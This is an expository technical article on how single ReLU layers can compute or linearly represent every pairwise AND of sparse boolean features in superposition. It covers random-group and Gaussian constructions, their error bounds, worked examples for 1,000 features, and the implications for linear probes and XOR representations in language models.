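# Computing pairwise ANDs and sparse boolean circuits in superposition

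## Sparse features, shared neurons and what counts as computing an AND

A neural-network layer computes in superposition when it computes more functions of its input than it has neurons. This is a topic in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out a trained network's algorithms from its weights and internal activity. Single neurons in trained networks often respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is that the network represents each property of its input across many neurons, and different properties share neurons, so it can represent more properties than it has neurons. A network must also combine these properties, and the logical AND is about the simplest way to do so. For example, a vision network might detect a car from "wheels at the bottom of the image" AND "windows at the top".

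*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) mainly showed that small trained networks can store features in overlapping directions. The only computation it studied was the absolute value, with 100 features on 40 neurons. *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* (Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni, January 2024) posed the task of computing the AND of every pair of features in one narrow layer. The same three then worked with Lawrence Chan on a formal treatment, *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024), which supplies most of the definitions below.

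### Features, directions and interference

A boolean feature is a property of the input that is either present (value 1) or absent (value 0). Let b be the list of values that m such features take on one input. The input is s-sparse if b contains at most s ones. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, treat sparsity as an observed fact about large models, while Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether even a significant fraction of features are sparse in practice.

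A ReLU layer with d neurons takes a list of numbers x and returns ReLU(Wx + w). W is a matrix of weights, w is a list of d constants called biases, and ReLU(z) = max(0, z) replaces every negative number with zero. The d results are the neurons' activations. The ReLU is the only nonlinear step, so the layer needs it to compute an AND.

An encoding is a matrix Φ with d rows and m columns that turns the list b into a vector of d numbers, a = Φb. Column k, written φ_k, is the direction of feature k, so a is the sum of the directions of the active features. A readout estimates one feature from a weighted sum of the d activations, plus a constant if needed. The directions can all be perpendicular, and each readout can be exact, as long as m is at most d. If m is larger, some directions must overlap, and the features are in superposition.

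Random directions show what the overlap costs. Draw each φ_k as a random vector of length 1 and read feature k with its own direction:

φ_k · Φb = b_k + (the sum of φ_k · φ_j over the other active features j).

The first term is the right answer and the rest is interference. The dot product of two random unit vectors in d dimensions averages zero and has a typical size of 1/√d. Up to s such terms are added with random signs, so they partly cancel, and their sum is typically about √(s/d). With 10,000 neurons and 16 active features that is 0.04, small enough to tell a 1 from a 0 easily. The total number of features does not appear in the formula, because an absent feature adds nothing to the activation vector a. It matters only when many readings must all be right, because the largest error among m readings exceeds the typical error by a factor that grows with the logarithm of m. In *The Ball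 and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) derive the exact distribution for directions with normally distributed entries. Given the activation vector, the readings of the absent features are independent normal draws that share a standard deviation very close to √(s/d).

This cancellation happens for typical inputs, but an adversary can choose active features whose overlaps with φ_k all have the same sign. The interference then grows like s/√d, up to a logarithmic factor, so a guarantee for every s-sparse input needs a width that grows with s². Vompa (2026) proves in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* that a width proportional to s·log m is enough for any single input fixed in advance. When s is a small constant, the two requirements hardly differ.

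Storage alone puts almost no limit on m, because for any fixed tolerance, the number of directions that can have all their pairwise overlaps below it grows exponentially with d. Computing with the stored features limits m more tightly.

### The universal AND task

The universal AND task, or U-AND, is to compute the AND of every pair of m boolean features with one ReLU layer, using as few neurons as possible. The inputs are s-sparse, and a readout must be able to recover each of the m′ = m(m−1)/2 ANDs from the layer to within a small error ε.

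The naive solution gives each pair of features its own neuron. For two boolean values x and y, ReLU(x + y − 1) is exactly their AND, because x + y − 1 is 1 when both are 1 and either 0 or −1 otherwise, and the ReLU turns the −1 into 0. The layer makes no errors and works even when the features aren't sparse, but it needs m(m−1)/2 neurons for m features, which is 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features.

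Nearly all of those neurons output zero on any sparse input. With five active features, only ten pairs have both features active, so only ten neurons fire. A narrower layer can therefore connect each neuron to a random group of features and use it for many pairs at once, though this causes some interference.

The neuron count excludes the readouts, and there is still one readout for each pair. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni have in mind a real network whose later parts read whichever ANDs they use, rather than one with a second layer containing a unit for every pair. In the basic version of the task, the layer also receives its m inputs on m separate coordinates, so only the neurons in the middle are shared. Adler and Shavit think this sidesteps some of the main difficulties, and they require inputs, neurons and outputs all to be in superposition.

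A more basic objection is that the ANDs may already be present in the input, so that the layer computes nothing new. A linear readout with no ReLU can estimate an AND to within 1/4. For example, (x + y)/2 − 1/4 gives −1/4 when both inputs are 0, 1/4 when exactly one is 1, and 3/4 when both are 1, while the correct values are 0, 0 and 1. No linear readout has a smaller worst-case error. For any linear function plus a constant, the values at (0,0) and (1,1) have the same sum as the values at (1,0) and (0,1). For AND, those sums are 1 and 0, so the errors at the four points must make up a difference of 1, and at least one of them must be 1/4 or more.

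An error of 1/4 is too large for later layers to combine ANDs reliably. Suppose a later neuron needs the sum of two ANDs, one of features 1 and 2 and one of features 3 and 4. Adding the two linear estimates gives (b₁ + b₂ + b₃ + b₄ − 1)/2, which doesn't depend on how the features are paired. The estimate is 1/2 whether only features 1 and 2 are active or only features 1 and 3 are, although the true sums are 1 and 0. The ReLU layer must bring the error far enough below 1/4 that such sums stay close to their true values.

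A readout with its own ReLU can compute the AND exactly from the raw input, as ReLU(x + y − 1), so what counts as computed depends on which readouts are allowed. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a case where this choice matters even for storage. As two features that share one dimension become very sparse, a decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. The argument for linear readouts in U-AND is that a neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum before applying its ReLU, so a linear readout captures the input that neuron's ReLU can receive.

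### From separability to a bounded error

A feature is usually called linearly represented if a hyperplane separates the activation vectors of inputs where it is present from those of inputs where it is absent. Equivalently, some linear readout is higher on every input with the feature than on any input without it. Hänni and colleagues call this a weak linear representation because the two groups of vectors can be arbitrarily close to each other.

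In their example, the inputs are all points (x, y) in the square with both coordinates between −1 and 1. Feature 1 is present when x is positive and feature 2 when y is positive, so each coordinate separates its own feature. They state that no ReLU layer of any width makes the AND of the two features separable. They argue that a layer with finite weights, followed by a readout, can stretch distances by at most some factor K. For a small positive t, the AND is 1 at (t, 1) and 0 at (−t, 1), but the readout can differ between these points by at most 2tK, which goes to 0 as t does.

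The argument is sound, but it proves something slightly different from the statement. Four neurons do separate the AND in the weak sense:

ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(−x − y) − ReLU(x − y) − ReLU(y − x) = (x + y) − |x − y| = 2·min(x, y),

and the smaller of two numbers is positive exactly when both are. What no layer can provide on the square is a gap. If a readout had to come within ε of 1 at the first point and within ε of 0 at the second, for every t, then ε would have to be at least 1/2, and a readout that always returns 1/2 does as well as that.

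The corrected version still shows why separability is too weak a condition here. Interference shifts every reading by roughly √(s/d), so any input closer to the boundary than that may land on the wrong side. Separability also doesn't fix the scale of a reading. On the square, the point (1, −0.1) has only one feature present but a coordinate sum of 0.9, while (0.1, 0.1) has both present but a sum of 0.2. The naive neuron fails because it relies on this sum.

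Hänni and colleagues therefore adopt a stricter definition. A set of features is ε-linearly represented in the activations a(x) if there are readouts r₁, …, r_m such that

|r_k · a(x) − f_k(x)| < ε for every feature k and every allowed input x,

where f_k(x) is the true value, 0 or 1. (They fold any constant term into r_k by treating one activation as fixed.) For ε below 1/2 this implies separability with a gap of at least 1 − 2ε, and it fixes the scale as well. The definition remains in use, for instance in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026). It concerns only what a readout can recover. Whether the activation vector is a sum of feature directions is a separate matter, and *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes the two as representation and accessibility.

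Features that meet this standard can be used as inputs to further logic gates. Suppose features k and l are ε-linearly represented, and a neuron with input weights r_k + r_l and bias −1 outputs ReLU(r_k · a + r_l · a − 1). Each dot product is within ε of its feature's true value, so the sum inside the ReLU is within 2ε of b_k + b_l − 1. The ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so the output is within 2ε of the correct AND. Hänni and colleagues prove a composition theorem of this kind with two neurons and an unspecified error; the single-neuron construction gives an explicit bound. The bound doubles with each further layer of gates. Starting from an error of 0.01, it reaches 0.64 after six layers, which is too large to guarantee that a 1 can be distinguished from a 0, so deep constructions have to remove error along the way.

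The definition limits the worst error on any single readout, whereas training usually minimises the sum of squared errors, and the two measures can rank layers in opposite orders. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni compare two possible outputs for an input on which exactly one AND is true. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 readouts. A layer that outputs 0 everywhere misses the true AND but has a total squared error of only 1. A layer whose readouts are each off by 0.01 clearly identifies the true AND but has a total squared error of about 50. They prefer the worst-case measure because later computation depends on identifying which ANDs are true.

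### Circuits and emulation

U-AND is a single step of logic, while a boolean circuit is a sequence of layers of logic gates in which each gate takes at most two values from the previous layer. A circuit is s-sparse on an input if the input and the output of every layer contain at most s ones. Even simple layers can break this condition. Given an input with s ones, negating all m features produces m − s ones, and computing every pairwise AND produces s(s−1)/2.

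A network emulates a circuit if readouts from its activations give the circuit's outputs to within a stated error. Hänni and colleagues define an emulation as an encoding Φ, a network and a set of readouts such that, for each allowed input b, every readout of the network's response to Φb is within ε of the corresponding output. They choose the weights at random and allow this condition to fail with negligible probability, meaning one that falls faster than any fixed power of 1/m. This probability is over the weights alone, for any allowed input fixed beforehand. When s is constant, there are only about m^s possible sparse inputs, so the probability that the condition fails for at least one of them is still negligible, and some single choice of weights works for all of them.

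A second version, called a mixed emulation, is meant for chaining layers. The given input readouts only have to recover b from the incoming vector to within ε_in, so the vector need not equal Φb exactly. The layer must then compute its outputs to within ε_out. A deep network works if each layer's output error is within the input error that the next layer allows.

Most of the results about width use Õ notation, which gives a growth rate and drops constants and powers of the logarithm. Widths of √m and √m·(ln m)² are both Õ(√m), but for m = 1,000,000 features the first is 1,000 neurons and the second is about 191,000.

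## Computing every pairwise AND with random groups of inputs

To solve U-AND with few neurons, Hänni and colleagues connect each neuron to a random group of features and recover each AND by averaging over many neurons. Their Theorem 1 covers the basic version of the task, in which every feature has its own input coordinate. They prove that for a fixed sparsity s, a fixed error ε and a large enough number of features m, one ReLU layer with d = Õ(1/ε²) neurons ε-linearly represents the AND of every pair. This width depends on m only through powers of log m, whereas the width of the naive layer, with one neuron per pair, grows as m².

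### The weights and the readout

Each neuron's input weight for each feature is drawn independently at random, and is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The theorem uses p = (log m)²/√d. Every neuron has bias −1. The weights are drawn once and stay fixed for all inputs.

If N of the features connected to a neuron are active, the neuron outputs ReLU(N − 1), which is 0 when N is 0 or 1 and N − 1 otherwise. A positive output therefore means that at least two of these features are active, but you can't tell from it which ones. For example, a neuron connected to features 1, 2 and 7 outputs 1 when only features 1 and 2 are active, and also when only features 2 and 7 are.

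The readout removes this ambiguity by averaging the outputs of several neurons. The code of feature k, written Γ(k), is the set of neurons that connect to k, and Γ(k, l) is the set of neurons that connect to both k and l. The readout for "k AND l" is the average output of the neurons in Γ(k, l). It gives each of them weight 1/|Γ(k, l)|, where |Γ(k, l)| is the number of neurons in the set, and gives all other neurons weight 0.

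The neurons in Γ(k, l) have k and l in common, but the rest of their groups differ at random. If k and l are both active, every neuron in the set outputs at least 1, and the average output is close to 1. If some other pair is active instead, only the few neurons whose groups also contain that pair respond, so the average is close to 0. As Shi and colleagues point out, choosing these readouts requires knowing the weights, which determine which neurons belong to each set.

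### How many neurons a set of features shares

A given neuron connects to all of r specified features with probability pʳ, so the expected number of such neurons is d·pʳ. The whole analysis depends on this count for r from 1 to 4.

| Features | Expected neurons connected to all of them | With p = log²m/√d | What the count determines |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | dp | √d · log²m | The size of a feature's code |
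| Two | dp² | log⁴m | How many neurons the readout averages |
| Three | dp³ | log⁶m/√d | The error when at least one feature of the pair is active |
| Four | dp⁴ | log⁸m/d | The error when neither feature is active |

With this choice of p, only the number of neurons connected to both of two given features is independent of d. Widening the layer doesn't change how many neurons each readout averages, but it makes overlaps of three or four codes rarer. Of the neurons in a readout, a fraction dp³/dp² = p also connect to a given third feature, and a fraction p² connect to two other given features.

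### The error in each of the three cases

Take a pair k, l and an input with s active features. For a neuron in Γ(k, l), let X be the number of other active features that connect to it. Each of them does so with probability p, independently of whatever put the neuron in Γ(k, l), so X has a binomial distribution. The neuron outputs

ReLU(b_k + b_l + X − 1),

and the readout averages this quantity over the set.

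When **both features are active**, s − 2 other features are also active and the output is 1 + X. The correct answer is 1, so the mean error is (s − 2)p.

**When one feature of the pair is active**, the output is X, and s − 1 other features are active. The correct answer is 0, so the mean error is (s − 1)p. This is the largest of the three mean errors, because the active member of the pair cancels the bias of −1, so every other active feature that connects to the neuron adds 1 to its output.

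**Neither feature active.** With s other features active, the output is ReLU(X − 1), which is positive only if at least two of them connect to the neuron. Since ReLU(X − 1) equals X − 1, plus 1 when X = 0, its mean is sp − 1 + (1 − p)ˢ. For small p this is about s(s − 1)p²/2, much smaller than the error in the other two cases.

The error is never negative, because every stray connection increases a reading. A true AND therefore always reads at least 1, and a false one at least 0. Subtracting half the largest error from every reading halves the worst-case error.

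The proof sketch in Hänni and colleagues uses cruder bounds. Each bound is the number of neurons that might respond wrongly, times the largest output any of them could have, divided by the size of Γ(k, l). With one feature active, this is about s·dp³·s/dp² = s²p, or s²·log²m/√d. With neither active, it is about s³·log⁴m/d. The exact means are smaller by a factor of about s, because most of the stray outputs are 1 and very few are close to s.

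The sketch then bounds the total error by O(log⁴m/√d), which gives a width of Θ(log⁸m/ε²). For fixed s, however, its two error bounds add up to only O(log²m/√d), so a width of order log⁴m/ε² would be enough. An appendix also derives the Õ(1/ε²) width, as the noise-free case of a layer that computes a chosen list of ANDs.

### Choosing the connection probability

Interference sets an upper limit on p. The mean error with one feature active has to stay below ε, so p must be less than ε/(s − 1).

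The lower limit on p comes from pairs that share no neurons and so have nothing to average. *Computation in Superposition*, a set of unsigned notes on the construction, derives this limit. A pair shares no neuron with probability (1 − p²)^d, which is about exp(−dp²). There are about m²/2 pairs, so the expected number without a shared neuron falls below 1 once dp² exceeds 2 ln m, or p > √(2 ln m/d).

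Both limits can hold only if √(2 ln m/d) < ε/(s − 1), or

d > 2(s − 1)²·ln m/ε².

The theorem has a 1/ε² factor because the error limit allows p to be at most proportional to ε, and the number of neurons a pair shares is proportional to p².

Each pair must share many neurons for the readout to average, because a single neuron's value for the AND is off by a full unit whenever a stray feature connects to it. The theorem also requires a failure probability that falls faster than every fixed power of 1/m. If dp² were C·ln m for a constant C, a given pair would share no neuron with probability m^(−C), which is only a fixed power. With dp² = log⁴m, the probability falls fast enough, and the sizes of all the sets Γ(k, l) stay within a small percentage of log⁴m when m is large. Setting p to ε, up to logarithmic factors, and solving dp² = log⁴m for d gives a width of 1/ε² times a power of log m.

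A small layer may have no suitable p. The notes use rough figures from Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, which extracted features from a small language model: about 4,000 features, 10 to 20 of them active at once, and about 500 neurons. The lower limit on p is then 0.18. But p must also be well below 1/s, which is between 0.05 and 0.1, so the two conditions conflict. At p = 0.03 the interference is tolerable, but only 36% of the pairs share a neuron.

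Readings also vary around their mean, which adds to the error. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, estimates the variance of a reading as roughly sp(1 − p)/(dp²). The numerator is the variance of the interference at one neuron, and the denominator is the number of neurons averaged. The ratio simplifies to s(1 − p)/(dp), which falls as p rises. Each neuron becomes noisier, but averaging over more neurons more than compensates. Newgas argues that the theorem uses a small p because its proof has to limit the interference at a single neuron.

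The mean error grows with p, and subtracting a constant can't remove it entirely because the error also depends on how many features are active. If feature k is the only active feature, the reading for "k AND l" is exactly 0, but if s − 1 other features are active too, the reading averages (s − 1)p. The mean error occurs because all the readout weights are positive. A readout with weights of both signs can cancel it, as happens with Gaussian weights.

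### A layer for 1,000 features

For example, a layer for m = 1,000 features, with at most s = 3 active, could have d = 16,000 neurons and connection probability p = 0.05. Each neuron then connects to about 50 features, and so to about 1,250 pairs. Each feature connects to about 800 neurons. Two features share about 40 neurons, three share about 2, and four share 0.1 on average, so most sets of four share none.

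When three features are active, about 116 of the 16,000 neurons respond. Three ANDs are true. Another 2,991 pairs have one active member, and the remaining 496,506 have none. The mean errors are

- both active: (3 − 2) × 0.05 = 0.05
- one active: (3 − 1) × 0.05 = 0.1
- neither active: 0.15 − 1 + 0.95³ ≈ 0.007.

In the case with one active feature, a pair's 40 neurons produce 4 units of stray output on average, with a standard deviation of just under 2. Dividing by 40 gives a typical false reading of 0.1, give or take 0.05. The naive layer uses 499,500 neurons, about 31 times as many as this layer.

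The value p = 0.05 was chosen for this size and doesn't come from the theorem's formula. With natural logarithms, the formula log²m/√d would give a p of about 0.38 here, and the mean error with one feature active would be about 0.75. For the formula to give 0.05, the layer would need about 911,000 neurons, more than the naive layer has. The powers of the logarithm make the proof work as m grows, but they make p far larger than necessary at m = 1,000.

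### The worst pair and the worst input

The theorem's standard is a bound on the error for every pair and every allowed input at once, so averages don't show whether the layer meets it. Shi and colleagues note that the theorem needs an explicit finite-width analysis before it can give a practical estimate. The estimates that follow are direct calculations for this example, not published results.

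When a pair shares exactly 40 neurons and one member is active alongside two other features, the stray output is the number of connections between those two features and the 40 neurons. It counts successes in 80 independent trials, each with probability 0.05. Which member of the pair is active doesn't affect the reading, so there are 499,500 pairs and 497,503 ways to choose the two other features, or about 2.5 × 10¹¹ combinations. The probability of 23 or more successes is about 5 × 10⁻¹², so roughly one combination should reach 23, giving a false AND a reading of 23/40, or about 0.58.

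Treating the combinations as separate chances can overstate the worst case, because many of them share features. Li and colleagues show that this overlap changes the required width in a different model, which uses threshold gates and Gaussian directions. The overlap has little effect on the estimate here.

A more important correction is that the number of neurons a pair shares varies around 40, with a standard deviation of about 6. The smallest number among the 499,500 pairs is only about 14. An average over fewer neurons is less stable, so the worst readings tend to come from pairs that share few. Allowing for this variation raises the largest false reading to about 0.7. The largest errors in the other two cases are around 0.4.

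Across all pairs and inputs, the readout is between 1 and about 1.4 when the AND is true, and between 0 and about 0.7 when it is false. A threshold at 0.85 would very probably classify every AND correctly on every allowed input. The layer does much worse as an ε-linear representation. Subtracting 0.35 from each readout reduces the worst error to about 0.35, but a linear readout of the raw inputs, with no neurons, has a worst error of only 0.25.

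However, fewer than one in a thousand inputs with three randomly chosen active features produce any false reading of 0.5 or more. So 16,000 neurons are enough if the layer has to be accurate on nearly all inputs, but not if it has to be accurate on every one.

The full guarantee is a stricter target and requires more neurons. Suppose every false reading must stay below 0.2, so that subtracting a constant leaves a worst error of 0.1. Chernoff's inequality, a standard bound on how often a sum of independent terms lands far from its mean, limits the chance of failure for one combination. Multiplying that limit by the number of combinations bounds the expected number of failures, which must be below 1. The best p is then about 0.043, and the layer needs about 250,000 neurons, half as many as the naive layer.

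The advantage over the naive layer grows with the number of features. For a million features and the same target, the calculation gives about 515,000 neurons, compared with 5 × 10¹¹ for the naive layer. A thousand times as many features require only about twice as many neurons, because the width grows with the logarithm of the number of combinations. More generally, setting p in proportion to ε/s gives a width of order s³·ln m/ε³. This has one logarithmic factor instead of the eight in log⁸m/ε², but one more factor of 1/ε.

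### The first version of the construction

The January 2024 post *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* uses the same weights and readout, and credits the idea to Vaintrob. It also uses p = log²m/√d and a bias of −1, and its argument covers the same three cases. The post gives the error as O(1/log²m), while the later theorem gives the width needed to reach a given error ε and shows how the bound in each case depends on s.

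Besides the theorem's result that each AND is readable, the post claims that the layer's activation vector is approximately a sum of nearly perpendicular directions, one for each true AND. The direction for "k AND l" has equal entries on the neurons in Γ(k, l) and zeros elsewhere. The post gives little proof of this claim, but the overlap counts show why it holds. In the example with 1,000 features, the directions for "1 AND 2" and "1 AND 3" each cover about 40 neurons and share about 2, so the cosine of the angle between them is about 0.05.

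The post's main argument makes p as small as possible while ensuring that all pairs share neurons, because a smaller p means less interference. But according to a footnote, a small p minimises the expected interference and may not improve the worst case. According to another, the post doesn't try to optimise the error term, and a sharper tail bound than Chernoff's might improve it.

The layer of 16,000 neurons shows that the first footnote's doubt was justified. Reducing p from 0.05 to 0.03 cuts the mean error with one feature active from 0.1 to 0.06. But each pair then shares only about 14 neurons on average, and a similar calculation to the earlier one shows that some false ANDs give readings of 1 or more, so no threshold can separate them from the true ones. Raising p to 0.1 doubles the mean error to 0.2, but each pair then shares about 160 neurons, and the largest false reading falls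 from about 0.7 to about 0.5.

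## Reading pairwise ANDs from a layer with random weights

Hänni and colleagues chose the weights of the random-group layer to suit the task, but they also prove, in Theorem 3, that a layer with random weights can linearly represent pairwise ANDs. Each weight is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero, much like the starting weights of an untrained network, and every bias is zero. For a fixed sparsity s, Õ(1/ε²) neurons are enough for such a layer to ε-linearly represent the AND of every pair of features, with a negligible probability of failure. The width grows at the same rate as for random groups.

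Only the readout is specific to ANDs. For one neuron, let w_k and w_l be its weights for features k and l. The readout for "k AND l" gives this neuron the weight

η · sign(w_k) · sign(w_l),

which is +η if the two weights agree in sign and −η if they differ. The scale η is the same for all neurons. Unlike a random-group readout, this one uses every neuron in the layer.

### From squared activations to the ReLU

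The idea comes from a layer that squares its input instead of applying a ReLU. One of its neurons outputs

(Σ w_j b_j)² = Σ w_j² b_j + 2 Σ w_i w_j b_i b_j,

where the last sum runs over pairs of features. It includes the term 2·w_k·w_l·b_k·b_l, which is nonzero only if k and l are both active. To isolate this term, multiply each neuron's output by w_k·w_l and average over the neurons. If the weights have variance 1, the term contributes 2·b_k·b_l on average. Every other term then contains an odd power of w_k or w_l, so it averages to zero. Half the average is therefore the AND, however many other features are active.

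A ReLU has no such expansion, but the symmetry behind the cancellation still applies. If feature l is absent, w_l has no effect on the neuron's output, so replacing w_l with −w_l changes only the sign of the readout weight. Both values of w_l are equally likely, so their contributions to the mean reading cancel. The same argument works if k is absent. Every false AND therefore has a mean reading of exactly zero, whereas in the random-group layer the mean can be as high as (s − 1)p.

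The argument works for any readout weight that changes sign whenever w_k or w_l does. Hänni and colleagues note that the product w_k·w_l would also work for a ReLU, with a different scale, and that they use signs for convenience.

### The size of the signal

The readings of true ANDs must have a mean above zero. Hänni and colleagues show that the mean per neuron is of order 1/√s, and a direct calculation gives the constants. We use weights of variance 1 and leave out η for now.

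Suppose first that only k and l are active. If a neuron's two weights agree in sign, its input has size |w_k| + |w_l| and is positive half the time, so its mean output is about 0.80. If the signs differ, the two weights partly cancel and the mean output is about 0.33. The two cases are equally likely, so the mean signed output is (0.80 − 0.33)/2, or about 0.23. The exact value is (√2 − 1)/√π.

Now suppose s′ other features are active. Their weights add a normal variable with variance s′ to the neuron's input. The sum w_k + w_l has variance 3.27 when the signs agree and 0.73 when they differ, so the standard deviation of the whole input is √(s′ + 3.27) or √(s′ + 0.73), respectively. For large s′ these differ by about 1.27/√s′. A ReLU's mean output is about 0.40 times the standard deviation of a zero-mean normal input. The signal is half the difference between the mean outputs in the two cases,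 or about 0.25/√s′.

The signal shrinks because the ReLU is nonlinear only at zero. If the other features push a neuron's input far above or below zero, small changes in w_k + w_l pass through unchanged or not at all. In both cases the output is a linear function of the two weights, and the readout averages this function to zero. Only neurons whose other inputs nearly cancel contribute to the signal, and they make up a fraction of order 1/√s′.

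### The error, and the error in Theorem 14

As more features become active, the noise grows and the signal shrinks. With s active features, a neuron's input has variance s, so the mean square of its output is s/2. If the AND is false, the signed output therefore has a standard deviation of √(s/2), or about 0.71√s. Averaging over d neurons divides this by √d. The scale η must raise the signal from 0.25/√s to 1, which multiplies the noise by about 4√s, so the typical error is about 2.8·s/√d.

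The other two combinations of activation and readout weight give the same growth rate. These figures are for large s, and the noise is for an input with neither feature active:

| Activation | Readout weight | Mean per neuron, AND true | Standard deviation per neuron, AND false | Typical error after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | w_k·w_l | 2 | 1.7·s | 0.9·s/√d |
| ReLU | w_k·w_l | 0.40/√s | 0.71·√s | 1.8·s/√d |
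| ReLU | sign(w_k)·sign(w_l) | 0.25/√s | 0.71·√s | 2.8·s/√d |

The earlier example had 1,000 features and 16,000 neurons. With exactly three features active, a Gaussian layer of that size has a signal of about 0.17 per neuron, and after rescaling, its false readings have a standard deviation of about 0.06 around zero. There are about 8 × 10¹³ combinations of an input and a false pair, and the largest error among them should be around 0.44. That is a little worse than the random-group layer's 0.35 and worse still than the 0.25 from a linear readout of the raw inputs. By the same estimate, the Gaussian layer would need roughly 310,000 neurons to reduce the largest error to 0.1.

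Theorem 14 extends the result to inputs already in superposition. The layer receives Φb, and the feature directions have overlaps of at most μ. Up to logarithmic factors, the theorem gives the error as the largest of sμ, a term that depends on how accurately the input features can be read, and the sampling noise √(s/d). This noise term is smaller than s/√d by a factor of √s. The proof appears to lose that factor in its final step, where it divides the output by the signal without also dividing the noise. Newgas estimates the variance of a reading in a similar dense layer as order s²/d, which agrees with an error of s/√d.

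The missing factor doesn't affect Theorem 3, which treats s as a constant. If s grows, the width must grow as s²/ε² rather than s/ε². For inputs in superposition, the bound in Theorem 14 still holds because its first term, of order sμ, is large enough to make up for the missing factor. If φ_k and φ_l overlap, a neuron's responses to the two features are correlated, so their signs agree slightly more or less than half the time. This shifts the reading by up to about sμ, even when the AND is false. When there are at least twice as many directions as dimensions, the Welch bound implies that some pair overlaps by at least 1/√(2d), so sμ is at least of order s/√d. The printed bound is too small only when the overlaps are much smaller than 1/√d, as when every feature has its own coordinate.

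Theorem 14 also shows that the readout vectors of different ANDs are nearly perpendicular, with overlaps of order 1/√d or μ, whichever is larger.

### Keeping the input length constant

With a ReLU, the signal depends on how many features are active, so one scale η can't suit every input. If η is set so that a true AND reads 1 when 16 features are active, the same readout gives about 3.6 when only k and l are active, because the signal is 0.23 instead of about 0.065. Theorem 3 is stated for all inputs with at most s active features, but its proof fixes η for a single signal strength. Theorem 14 explicitly requires the missing condition, that all input vectors have nearly the same length r, because the variance of a neuron's input depends only on that length. If the feature directions are nearly perpendicular and have length 1, inputs with exactly s active features all have length about √s,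 so they meet the condition.

For other inputs, Theorem 18 supplies a two-layer network that evens out the lengths. Given an activation vector a of length at most √s₀, it returns approximately

a + √(s₀ − |a|²) · v,

where v is a fixed random vector of length about 1. The first layer measures |a|. It applies random weights and a ReLU, and the sum of its outputs is proportional to |a|, with a relative error of order 1/√d. The second layer turns this measurement into √(s₀ − |a|²). That function traces a quarter of a circle, which a sum of about d ReLUs can approximate with short straight segments. The network then adds that multiple of v to the original vector.

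A random v is nearly perpendicular to a, so their squared lengths add up to |a|² + (s₀ − |a|²) = s₀. It is also nearly perpendicular to every feature direction, so it changes each feature's reading by only about √(s₀/d). With s₀ = 16 and four active features, the added vector has a squared length of 12, as if 12 more features were active. A sparse input therefore becomes as noisy as the densest input allowed. Placing this network in front of the Gaussian layer increases the depth from one layer to three.

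A probe that only has to distinguish true ANDs from false ones doesn't need this correction. False readings centre on zero for any input length, and true readings are larger when fewer features are active.

### Readable but not used

The weights in these theorems are random, and the proof involves no later layer. So a linear probe, a readout fitted to a network's activations, can recover an AND that the network never uses. Hänni and colleagues conclude that a successful probe may not be strong evidence that a model uses a concept, even if the probe's direction explains a large share of the variance. They apply the same caution to sparse autoencoders, which learn a large set of feature directions from a model's activations. Shi and colleagues also distinguish between what can be read from activations and what the model uses, and they ask for evidence of downstream effects, such as how changing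 a feature affects behaviour.

The XOR of two features, which is true when exactly one of them is present, equals b_k + b_l − 2·(b_k AND b_l). Since the Gaussian layer makes each single feature readable as well as each AND, a linear readout can recover every XOR, with about twice the AND's error.

Hänni and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for a puzzling observation about language models. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024), Marks took true and false statements about the locations of cities, some containing "not", and put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. Linear probes on a middle layer of LLaMA-2-13B could detect whether exactly one of "starts with Alice" and "contains not" was true. The model has no obvious reason to compute this XOR. A linear probe that uses only the two separate features can get at most three of their four combinations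 right, or 75% if all four are equally common. Marks found probes with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy for every XOR tested, including the XOR of containing "true" and containing "banana".

If XORs were as prominent as ordinary features, probes should generalise badly. Suppose someone trains a probe for feature k on data where feature l is always absent, so that k and "k XOR l" have the same value. The probe would learn an equal mixture of the two directions. On data where l is always present, the two values are opposite, and Marks calculates that the probe's accuracy would drop to 50%. In practice, probes often generalise considerably better.

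The random layer suggests why. Averaged over the other active features, an active feature k adds about w_k/2 to a neuron's output. If l is also active, the pair adds a further w_k·w_l/√(2πs). The direction for the AND is therefore only about 0.8/√s times as long as the direction for a single feature, or one fifth as long with 16 features active. A probe trained without l would still mostly track k. Measurements agree qualitatively. In Marks's data, the two separate features lay along the first and third principal components (ordered by variance), while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth onwards. In a small trained layer, Newgas similarly found that reading an XOR took larger readout weights than reading a single feature, so training methods that penalise large weights would usually favour the single feature.

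### Tests of the explanation

Marks had tested a version of this explanation before Hänni and colleagues published theirs, and the result went against it. Shuffling the entries within LLaMA-2-13B's weight matrices erases what the model has learned but preserves many of the weights' statistics. In the shuffled model, probes could still read "Alice" and "not" separately, but the probe for their XOR did no better than the 75% baseline. Marks concluded that being high-dimensional probably isn't enough for a network to produce XORs by chance. Marks thought the most likely explanation was that the trained model computes many useful features that each correlate weakly with the XOR, and that a probe combines them.

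The theorems assume a small number of equally strong active features, but the shuffled model does not fit this assumption. If the directions of k and l each account for a fraction q of the activation vector's squared length, the typical error of the product readout is about 1.8/(q√d). In a layer of d = 5,120 neurons, the width of LLaMA-2-13B's activation vectors, the error is about 0.12 when q is 20% but about 2.5 when q is 1%, which is too large to read the AND. Shuffling removes the trained layers that carry "Alice" from the start of a statement to its last token, where the probe reads it. The word may leave a trace there that is strong enough to read alone but too weak for the XOR. The experiment therefore rules out the claim that every random network represents XORs, but a nonlinear layer could still make XORs readable when the trained features entering it are strong.

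An experiment by a commenter on the same post supports this reading. The commenter passed lists of random +1s and −1s through ten random ReLU layers with skip connections, which add each layer's input to its output. Probes couldn't recover XORs of the input values unless the input contained many copies of each value. The error formula predicts this for a single layer. When every input value is nonzero, s is the length of the list, and s/√d is small only if the width d is far greater than s². Repeating each value helps because it replaces many weak features with fewer, stronger ones.

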